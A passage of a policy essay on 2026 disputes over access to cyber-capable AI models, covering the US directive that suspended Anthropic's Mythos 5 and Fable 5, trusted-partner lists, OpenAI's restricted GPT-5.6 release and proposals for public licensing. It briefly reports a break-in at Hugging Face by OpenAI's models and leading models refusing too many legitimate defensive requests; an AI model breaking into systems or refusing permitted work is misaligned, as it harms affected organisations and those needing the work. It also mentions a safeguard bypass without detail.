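The administration said that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had not responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported another worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That would help explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, the model whose safeguards Amazon had bypassed. It would also mean the dispute was partly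 about Anthropic's choice of users, which better safeguards on Fable could not resolve.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist, Reuters reported. This history made the unexplained order harder to accept as a purely technical judgement, though it doesn't prove that Lutnick acted in retaliation.

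Developers and officials also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it unlocks, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would give officials a common basis for intervening, although one drafted by developers might understate the risks of their own products.

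### Who lost access and who kept it

The directive restricting foreign nationals' access took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including American companies and government agencies.

The White House limits were meant to keep the models from foreign intelligence services, but parts of the NSA also appear to have lost access. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026) cites two unnamed people. One said that some analysts had received notice that they would lose the model, and the other said that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The defence editor of *The Economist*, citing a US official, wrote that the agency's red teams had lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Glasswing.

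Anthropic's other models stayed available, and some organisations kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* relayed a Bloomberg report that Cisco and Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, still had it. Anthropic had invited ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to join Glasswing, but ENISA now learned that it would not get access.

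The Next Web concluded that who kept access depended on the export rule rather than merit, but three cases, two American companies and one European agency, are thin evidence for that. The directive also did not appear to specify which Glasswing members could keep the preview, so Anthropic still had to make some choices itself, and it did not publish its criteria.

### The security experts' open letter

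On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the directive. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories that evening, and Reuters soon reported more than 80. The signatories included Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security; Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the software-security company Veracode; and the computer scientist Paul Vixie.

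The signatories argued that the Fable bypass had only enabled secure code review, in which programmers look for flaws to fix them, and that officials should not treat this as an offensive capability. According to SC Media, they called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and pointed to similar capabilities in other American models and in Kimi. On this view, the directive did little to hinder attackers, who could use other models, but took away a tool defenders had been relying on. *Cyber security experts warn White House of 'dangerous' Anthropic ban* (The Independent, 2026) quotes the signatories as calling it "dangerous" to take the best capabilities from defenders without good reason. They also asked for more transparency about AI restrictions.

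These claims are in some tension. If other models are nearly as good, defenders could switch to them too and would lose little without Fable 5. The signatories could reply that even a small advantage matters to defenders, or that replacing a tool without notice is disruptive. Their argument that the directive achieved little is stronger than their argument that it did great harm. They also wrote before Reuters reported Lutnick's concern about foreign military intelligence. Showing that the jailbreak was minor does not resolve concern about who was receiving Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with.

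### The trusted-partner list and the lifting of the restriction

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued for the next two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios saw. He removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor reported that the exemption covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The licence requirement remained for everyone else, and the letter gave no exemption for Fable 5.

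Lutnick called the organisations in the annex "trusted partners", the phrase Trump had used in his order, but he approved them under export-control law, more than a month before the order's framework was due. The annex is the clearest documented case in 2026 of the US government deciding, organisation by organisation, who could use an offensive-capable model. Lutnick wrote that he had considered the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. That explains why he was willing to relax the restriction, but an organisation left off the list could not learn from it what to change. He also reserved the right to alter the list "at any time". According to Semafor, European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

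On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, as reported in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He confirmed the decision on X and said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that, by its own measurement, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. With the classifier, Fable would also refuse harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined both the new safeguards and those in place when Lutnick issued the directive, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

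Anthropic also committed to giving government officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, telling them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. It also committed to taking part in the clearinghouse and working towards a voluntary industry standard. These commitments mostly concern testing and release.

Anthropic continued to discuss who could use Mythos 5 with officials even after the licence requirement ended. It wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend the model to other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. It did not explain what would happen if it admitted a partner without official agreement, but it had good reason not to do so after losing both models within hours on 12 June.

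### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that Cairncross' office and the White House's science policy office had asked the company to offer the model only to government-approved partners at first. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

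Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that it drew up a list and informed officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Altman was in a good position to know, but he had a reason to attribute the delay to Washington. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the request, but the claim that officials vetted each customer depends on press reports and an internal memo.

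Fortune reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. No directive to OpenAI like Lutnick's letter to Anthropic is public. But officials made the request less than two weeks after Lutnick had effectively shut down Anthropic's best models, and OpenAI could reasonably have wondered what would happen if it refused. After the June order, Davis Wright Tremaine had asked whether the government might use voluntary reviews to impose "soft mandates", meaning demands that a company feels unable to refuse even though no law requires it to comply. The GPT-5.6 request may have been an example, but there is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI.

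OpenAI agreed to the limited release but wrote that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. The company planned to make the models generally available within weeks, and later released GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three versions, to the public with its standard safeguards.

### CNBC's report and the official denial

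According to Constantin's July report for CNBC, the White House was dictating access to new models. The administration officially denied that companies needed its approval. The denial was consistent with Trump's order, which makes the framework voluntary, and with Lutnick's decision to end the licence requirement on Anthropic's models.

Both accounts can be accurate. A developer might have no legal duty to seek approval and still send officials a list of customers and wait for an answer. Documents from June show that this, or something close to it, happened in two cases. Lutnick approved organisations for Mythos 5 by name, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The documents do not establish how far the practice had spread by mid-July, so the public has had to rely mainly on reporting for that.

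On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for its standards and legal authority for restricting customers' access, and for the names of the responsible agencies and officials. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they also asked how officials record changes that they informally press a developer to make, particularly when the alternative might be an export control. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days and thought a lasting system would need a statute.

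They wrote that officials could not be passive, citing the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. But they also warned that sudden restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. During the break-in, they wrote, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests.

The senators asked how affected companies could rebut or appeal a decision. Their examples, such as presenting technical evidence and fixing a problem, suit a developer whose model officials want to restrict. They are less suited to a small testing firm that officials have left off a list, because the firm may have no model to defend and may not know that anyone considered it.

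### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Conner noted that the administration had still not published it by mid-October. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its release. The signatories included the consumer group Public Citizen, the free-market R Street Institute and the National Association of Voice Actors. They sent copies to Lutnick and Cairncross, among others.

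The secrecy made it harder for organisations to seek access, and firms reportedly did not know how to become trusted partners. The government has good reason to keep the capability tests classified, since publishing them could reveal what officials know about particular forms of attack. That risk does not seem to require secrecy about who may apply or where to send an application. Anthropic publishes both for its own programme, and its requirements are detailed enough for a firm to see what evidence it lacks.

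The administration's wish to test models first also caused a dispute with Britain. The administration reportedly asked that developers withhold new models from AISI until the US had finished testing them. This would be a change from the spring, when AISI and the US government both tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. A delay would matter to people outside government because AISI publishes many of its results, while Trump's order provides for classified tests. AISI still had access to at least some new models, since it published its test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December.

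By October, the government also took part in Anthropic's regular application process, through the joint reviews for Specialized Access. Unlike Lutnick's annex, that tier gives organisations somewhere to apply and a published list of what to submit. But a rejected applicant may never learn whether the company or the government objected.

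## The case for leaving the decision with developers

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI still decided most kinds of access application themselves. The case for letting them continue is that they know their models best, can see how people use them, can change a rule or close an account quickly, and suffer when a customer does harm. These are good reasons to let a developer monitor and suspend users, but weaker reasons to let it make the final decision on who gets access.

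### Two versions in spring 2026

In its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic argued for giving only a small group of users access to Mythos Preview. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, and some might release them carelessly, so it wanted the maintainers of the most important software to fix their flaws first. It offered them and other participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the plan in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

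OpenAI argued for admitting far more people. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week later, described plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams using objective criteria such as identity checks, which OpenAI hoped to automate. The company did not think anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Later that month, its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argued that confining these models to a very small number of partners "misses the central challenge", because criminals would use whatever tools they could get in the meantime.

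The two companies disagreed mainly about safeguards. OpenAI believed its own were good enough for broad deployment of its current models, whereas Anthropic did not yet trust its safeguards to contain Mythos Preview. OpenAI was also cautious with its most permissive models. It first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. In May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the next version.

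The programmes have since grown much more alike. Anthropic has opened its lowest tier to individuals. OpenAI offered Red to individuals in August, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), but has since stopped taking their applications.

### What developers know

A gatekeeper needs to know what each access tier gives its users, and the developer can measure this before anyone else has the model. In August, OpenAI reported how often its models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its public safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, available under Red, completed 95%. Blue removed the automated filters but made little difference because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse such requests. An outsider might have expected Blue to unlock much more.

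Outside testers can learn these things too if a developer gives them the model, as AISI and Irregular have shown. Knowing a model well is also little help in judging an applicant. Judging whether a testing firm is a front for criminals requires knowing about its owners, staff and clients, and a government may know more about them than an AI company does.

Developers can also misjudge how long a restriction will be useful. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had outperformed Mythos Preview on a range of hacking exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

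A stronger argument for the developers is that they hold records of how their models are used. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a year of investigations at Anthropic into how attackers use AI. The findings cast doubt on the assumption that attackers' technical sophistication or range of techniques is a good measure of how dangerous they are. A licensing body without access to such cases might screen applicants for the wrong things. OpenAI also compares suspected misuse with outside intelligence to identify attackers and stolen accounts.

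But the records have gaps. OpenAI acknowledged that it may see less when customers use its models through another company's platform. It also treats use under zero data retention, where it does not keep a customer's requests, as use it cannot see. OpenAI warned that malicious actors already spread their work across several models, accounts and platforms, so no single developer sees all of it. Anthropic has a similar problem on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that does not yet support the human review of safety flags Anthropic normally requires. For now, Anthropic offers its programme there only to organisations with an exemption from data retention, whose activity it is less able to review.

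Even complete records would be more useful for monitoring users than for deciding whom to admit. A new applicant has at most a history of ordinary requests, which a patient attacker could keep clean.

### Speed and the cost of mistakes

If the risk rises, OpenAI can block more requests, reduce a customer's usage, make the customer sign in again, move them to a lower tier or remove their access. It can do this to one account without affecting others. The Commerce Department also acted quickly in June, but its directive led Anthropic to turn off two models for everyone.

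Removing a user's access quickly cannot retrieve an exploit the user has already copied. Quick changes to the eligibility rules can also hurt honest users. A solo researcher who read OpenAI's August announcement and began preparing for Red would have found by late November that they could no longer apply. New attacks may require new safeguards within hours, but decisions about whether individuals can apply are seldom that urgent. The need for speed justifies letting a company suspend someone at once, but not making it the only judge of whether the suspension was fair, since someone else could review it afterwards.

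Developers also have a reason to screen applicants carefully. A company that admits a criminal may lose customers, face lawsuits or provoke the government, and Anthropic learned in June how damaging it can be to provoke the government. An official who approved the same applicant might lose much less.

Still, the developer bears only part of the loss when its model is misused. If an extortion gang uses the model to lock a hospital's records, the hospital and its patients bear the rest. The law might shift some of that loss back to the developer, but how much is uncertain. OpenAI makes approved users responsible for staying within their permitted scope and requires them to accept its policy against cyber abuse. Those terms bind the user but do not settle whether a victim who never agreed to them could recover money from OpenAI.

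Wrongly admitting someone is also riskier for a developer's reputation than wrongly refusing someone. An admitted attacker can carry out a public break-in that investigators trace to the model, whereas a refused defender is usually left with unfinished work, which attracts no attention. A company worried mainly about its reputation would therefore refuse too many people. Its wish for revenue gives it a reason to admit more, but that reason is strongest for the customers who spend the most.

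### Applicants who are also competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own security products while deciding which security companies may use their best models. When Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security in August, it was already working with some partners to add the model to their products, but it told other vendors to register their interest. A company selling a rival scanner therefore needed permission to use a model that Anthropic's own scanner already had.

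OpenAI is in a similar position. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists both Codex Security, an OpenAI tool that finds and helps fix flaws in code, and a partner programme through which OpenAI approves companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco to build its cyber capabilities into their products.

Anthropic had a safety reason to begin with Claude Security, whose customers never prompt the model. But a competitor could design its scanner the same way, so the reason justifies a short head start at most. By December, Anthropic was accepting applications for such products and required separate approval for each. The applicant must explain what the product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it. That information helps Anthropic judge the risk, but it could also help Anthropic compete, so a vendor might reasonably want someone else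 to read it.

Some evidence suggests that developers do not systematically exclude competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, were among Glasswing's launch partners. Anthropic has also admitted smaller vendors, including Cycode and ArmorCode (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). Anthropic makes money from the vendors it admits, so refusing a competitor would also mean losing a customer. Once Glasswing's credits ran out, it planned to charge participants $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million tokens the model produced.

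These examples show that there is no blanket ban on competitors. They are weaker evidence about close cases, because vendors have more reason to publicise being granted access than being refused it. A company could also favour itself without refusing anyone, by approving rivals' products a few months after launching its own.

### Large customers

Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, Axios reported. Yet OpenAI's action plan that month gave priority to major security platforms, the largest cloud companies and the financial sector, among others, because OpenAI said they could protect thousands or millions of other users. OpenAI intended to reach smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities through intermediaries such as security contractors, because it said many could not operate the models themselves.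 This is sensible for a hospital with no security staff, but less useful for a hospital engineer who can write and run her own test and needs the result quickly.

Choosing organisations by their reach can also affect competition between them. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, argued that all relevant institutions should have access to technology like Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Michael Theurer, the bank's chief supervisor, wanted European governments and the European Commission to seek access from Anthropic or the Trump administration. *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that only a handful of US banks had the model at the time. Anthropic may have picked those banks purely for their importance, but the banks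 still got a head start on their European competitors.

Published tiers now limit favouritism to some extent. A small testing firm can read what evidence Anthropic wants, and a contract with OpenAI does not secure approval. If either company turned down a firm that met every published condition, the firm could cite those conditions in a complaint. But Anthropic warns that matching a listed description does not guarantee approval, which leaves it room to prefer one qualified applicant over another. Outsiders would need acceptance rates for large and small applicants to know whether it does.

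Scorah and Petras (2026) objected in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* that Anthropic had turned to powerful companies but not to any labour union, civil society group or AI accountability organisation. They founded an alliance of accountability groups, so they were partly arguing for their own field. Most such groups don't maintain widely used software, so Anthropic had little reason to give them a tool for scanning it. The groups have a better claim to a say in how Anthropic chooses its users, since people who never apply for access still depend on the hospitals and banks that Anthropic includes or leaves out.

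### Private control of national defences

Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* warned in April that restricting Mythos centralised power in a barely regulated company. It quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that one private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. The restriction also concentrated risk, because it gave thieves more reason to steal the model itself.

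Public bodies also had to wait for companies to give them access. In mid-April, OpenAI was not offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies for their own defence and said it would assess their access through its internal review. In June, the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA had received access to Mythos Preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), though ENISA's place fell through after the US directive. The companies may have had good reasons for each decision, but they were deciding how soon governments and allies could prepare for attacks on their own systems, and voters had no say.

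OpenAI has partly conceded the point. As it opened its programme to vetted federal, state and local agencies, Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said the company did not believe it should be the "sole determinants" of who gets its tools and whose needs come first, Gold reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*. Baker said the company would take some guidance from the White House, which suggests that she wanted officials to help set priorities, but she did not propose that anyone outside OpenAI review its refusals. Anthropic similarly wrote in April that an independent body, bringing together companies and public organisations, might be the ideal home for large-scale security projects like Glasswing, but it did not propose letting that body decide individual applications.

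A more modest version of this case would let developers handle applications and monitoring while others help decide which sectors and uses matter most. This would reduce developers' power over national priorities, but rejected applicants would still have to appeal to the company that turned them down.

### Applying to another company

Supporters of private control can reply that an applicant rejected by one developer may still go to a competitor, whereas a single national authority could shut that applicant out of every model. This argument was weak in early April, when Anthropic believed it was well ahead, but became stronger once GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview.

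But both companies restricted their strongest capabilities, so an equally good model was not necessarily available. In August, many defenders were encountering high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The two programmes have grown more similar, which has made the problem worse for some applicants. If Anthropic overlooks a testing firm's accreditation, OpenAI may well notice it and approve the firm. But an independent researcher who wants to develop exploits usually can't turn to the other company, because both reserve that work for organisations.

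## The case for a public licensing authority

An independent researcher who wants to develop exploits with the leading models has nowhere else to apply if both companies exclude them. A public authority could take the researcher's application, judge it by criteria written into law, and allow an appeal. But most people who call for the government to license AI want it to control which companies may build powerful models or which models may be sold, and they seldom address who may use them.

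### Licensing developers, models and users

A government could license developers, so that a company needs permission to build advanced models. It could also approve models before release, or license users, so that a hospital or testing firm needs a permit before any developer lifts cyber safeguards for it. Even very strict control of developers and models would leave Anthropic to decide whether the hospital's engineer gets the exploit she asks for.

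CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI advocated licensing powerful frontier models in 2023. The federal government later opposed attempts by US states to regulate such models. Licensing returned to the debate in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. More than 60 allies of President Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous systems before release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. They wanted the government to vet AI systems, not customers. But they also compared AI with nuclear materials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. That comparison would support vetting customers too, since governments control who may hold nuclear materials.

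In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for AI regulation, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release (Fortune, 2026). Testing is a weaker demand than approval, and Axios reported that even administration officials who supported tests had backed away from requiring government approval.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than those officials in June, in the same week as the Commerce Department's directive. He had previously favoured disclosure rules, because he thought a law written too early would impose pointless duties and miss the main risks. Partly because of Mythos Preview, he came to think it was time for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that qualified third parties test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research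 that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

Under Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the duties would fall on developers that use more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic considers licensing the outside evaluators. In extreme cases, a government agency could also seek to limit access to models already on sale. This would affect users as a group, and the agency would not assess them individually.

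OpenAI's milder plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the main federal institution for frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a release. In September, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, but he did not renew the company's 2023 support for licensing.

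Members of Congress have proposed stronger government powers over AI models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model by emergency order if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before release and generally follow its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Three senators were also negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

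Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what the party would do about AI. Trump has asked a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to recommend how to oversee AI. Its recommendations are due in early February 2027, 120 days after he created it, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

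### Published criteria for trusted partners

The clearest proposal about users is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026). The Federation wanted to keep Trump's June order but change two parts of it.

The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. One change the Federation proposed was for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that houses CAISI, to publish criteria based on an organisation's function, after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. A hospital could then see whether its work qualified it and what it had to prove. How much independent researchers benefited would depend on whether NIST counted finding flaws as a qualifying function or looked only at who runs important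 systems.

The other change would add outside assessors for covered frontier models. The Federation objected that the NSA's director both helps set the classified threshold and decides which models exceed it, with no outsider to catch errors. The director does have to consult other officials, as the think tank IAPS noted, but they all work for the same administration. The Federation wanted the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and restrictions on their outside work mean they don't depend on AI developers for money. They would be a useful check on technical mistakes but a weaker one on political pressure, because they depend on the government for their work and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

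### Why a public authority might choose users better

Attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids are a national security problem, and voters can hold a government responsible for its response in a way they can't hold a company. One critic in Just Security was relieved by Anthropic's restraint but alarmed that the government had relied on a company's goodwill instead of the law. Lehane acknowledged that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules, and argued that democratically accountable standards would reduce the concentration of power.

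This is a good argument for letting Congress set the criteria for access, but a weaker one for having officials judge every application, because companies could apply those criteria themselves.

Officials' access to intelligence gives them a stronger claim to take part in individual decisions. A testing firm's certificates may be genuine even if its owners secretly work for a foreign intelligence service, and a government agency is more likely than an AI company to know. Officials were reportedly concerned about a South Korean company's access to Mythos, which suggests that they sometimes judge an applicant's connections differently than a developer does. Anthropic already reviews applications for its highest tier with the government, and in its framework it asked for more help with vetting and verifying users. It also proposed legal protection for developers that share vetting practices,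 and a threat-intelligence centre to combine developers' records of misuse with government reports.

Sharing of this kind could provide much of the benefit without a licensing authority. It would work less well when an agency cannot give a company the classified evidence behind a warning. The company would then have to trust the warning or ignore it, whereas an official with clearance could read the evidence and decide. Agencies probably have no intelligence on most students and new two-person firms, so officials would have to rely on much the same documents as companies do.

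A statute could also give applicants rights that neither company offers. It could require the authority to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline, and give written reasons for a refusal, and it could let someone outside the authority overturn the decision. Anthropic's framework includes similar protections for developers, such as equal treatment and fast review by a court, and a hospital that was refused access would need them just as much. Classified evidence would make an appeal harder, though, because an applicant cannot rebut an allegation it is not allowed to see.

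Finally, every developer could rely on the same licensing decision. A testing firm now has to prove its identity and experience separately to Anthropic and OpenAI, which have different rules about work for clients. With a public licence, it could do this once. The authority could also withdraw a criminal's licence for all developers at once, which matters because attackers spread their work across several companies' models.

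A mistaken refusal would also apply at every company. The authority could limit this harm by making its licence sufficient for access but not necessary, so that companies could still admit unlicensed applicants themselves. Honest researchers would then have a second chance, but so would attackers whom the authority had turned away. Congress would also have to decide whether companies must serve licence holders. If companies could refuse for commercial reasons, a licensed security vendor might still lack access to a competitor's model.

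### Secrecy and political favour

Many complaints about government control in 2026 were about how officials exercised it. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight objected to the June directive because there were no rules on who could switch a model off or what evidence they needed. A licensing statute could set those rules.

A public licensing authority could also reduce secrecy. A Semafor columnist observed that the government has no secret methods for approving medicines or testing car safety. An article in Tech Policy Press pointed out that drug and vehicle regulators use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can eventually review. The Semafor columnist partly defended the White House, arguing that officials had no settled test to publish and would want to keep offensive cyber capabilities private anyway.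 Neither reason justifies keeping the rules for applicants secret.

Political favour is harder to remove. In May, Fortune reported that technology billionaires had convinced Trump to back off an earlier version of his order. A president who listens to some companies and is in dispute with others might also treat those companies' customers differently. Amodei wanted protection against favouritism built into any power to block models, and Anthropic's framework suggests ways to provide it. For example, an agency might have to ask a court to impose penalties, and might be allowed to act only on specified violations rather than on its own assessment of risk.

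Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill along these lines that Anthropic later sent to members of Congress. The government could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. These limits would have made June's sudden directive much harder to issue. Anthropic had an interest in that, but other developers would get the same protection.

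These limits are harder to apply to licensing users. A judge can hear a rare case about blocking a model, but courts could not approve every penetration tester. Officials would have to make most of the decisions, and they could harm an unpopular applicant just by delaying its renewal. Requiring them to meet deadlines and give written reasons would make this easier to detect. A licensing authority would still give a vindictive administration power over thousands of organisations, a danger that good drafting can reduce but not eliminate.

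### Staff and speed

CAISI had completed more than 40 model evaluations by early May. But in Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, Georgetown University researcher Jessica Ji said it lacked the technical staff and computing power of the big technology companies. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting initiative, had made deep cuts to US security teams. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, said outside testers lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

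These shortages affect model testing. Vetting users requires different staff, who can check businesses, identities and references, and possibly far more of them. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of potential users, and if even a small share applied, the workload would far exceed 40 evaluations. Anthropic chose its own application rules and was still running late on Red Team reviews. An authority could manage more easily if it licensed only the most dangerous uses and left basic defensive access to companies. But a solo researcher who wants to develop exploits would benefit only if the authority accepted individuals.

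National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross opposes regulation partly because he thinks it would be too slow. He said in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and be obsolete within 48 hours of being completed, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He wanted a flexible framework in which companies and officials share information.

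His argument is stronger against technical tests written into a statute than against licensing users. Models' security skills are improving so quickly that even the annual review of coverage that Anthropic proposed as a minimum might be too slow. But whether a testing firm is genuine, employs qualified people and has its client's permission doesn't change with each new model. Congress could set those criteria in law and let an agency update the list of tasks that need a licence.

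Access has been restricted even without a statute. Cairncross' own office reportedly joined in asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. That arrangement gave officials flexibility, but a company that wanted the model had no published way to apply.

Slow decisions on applications would be a more serious problem. The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and allows release if the government misses its deadline. Applying the same rule to users would give attackers access whenever officials fell behind. A safer rule would give applicants whose decisions are overdue temporary access to defensive tasks, much as Anthropic does during Red Team reviews. The hospital's engineer still couldn't wait 30 days in an emergency, so she would need a licence beforehand.

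### Foreign defenders and small firms

A US authority would answer to American voters, so it would have less reason to care about a hospital in Poland that was refused access. Any national licensing system has this fault, although the June directive was an extreme example. Refusing foreign defenders could hurt Americans too. For example, the router fixes that followed CERT Polska's work protected users in every country. Alex Stamos, who helped coordinate the letter against the directive, told Tech Policy Press that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, though not unbeatable, so foreign defenders would lose something by being shut out.

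The authority could accept licences issued by allied governments, whose agencies probably know their own applicants better. This would not help defenders in countries whose licences it does not accept. Leaving the decision with developers would not fully protect those defenders' access either, because the leading companies are American and the US government can restrict their exports.

Licensing might also favour large companies, because established developers can afford compliance costs that might stop a smaller competitor. When OpenAI asked California in August to add requirements to its AI safety law, Fortune (2026) described this as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules. Lehane wanted national requirements to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and warned against entrenching incumbents. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt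 small developers.

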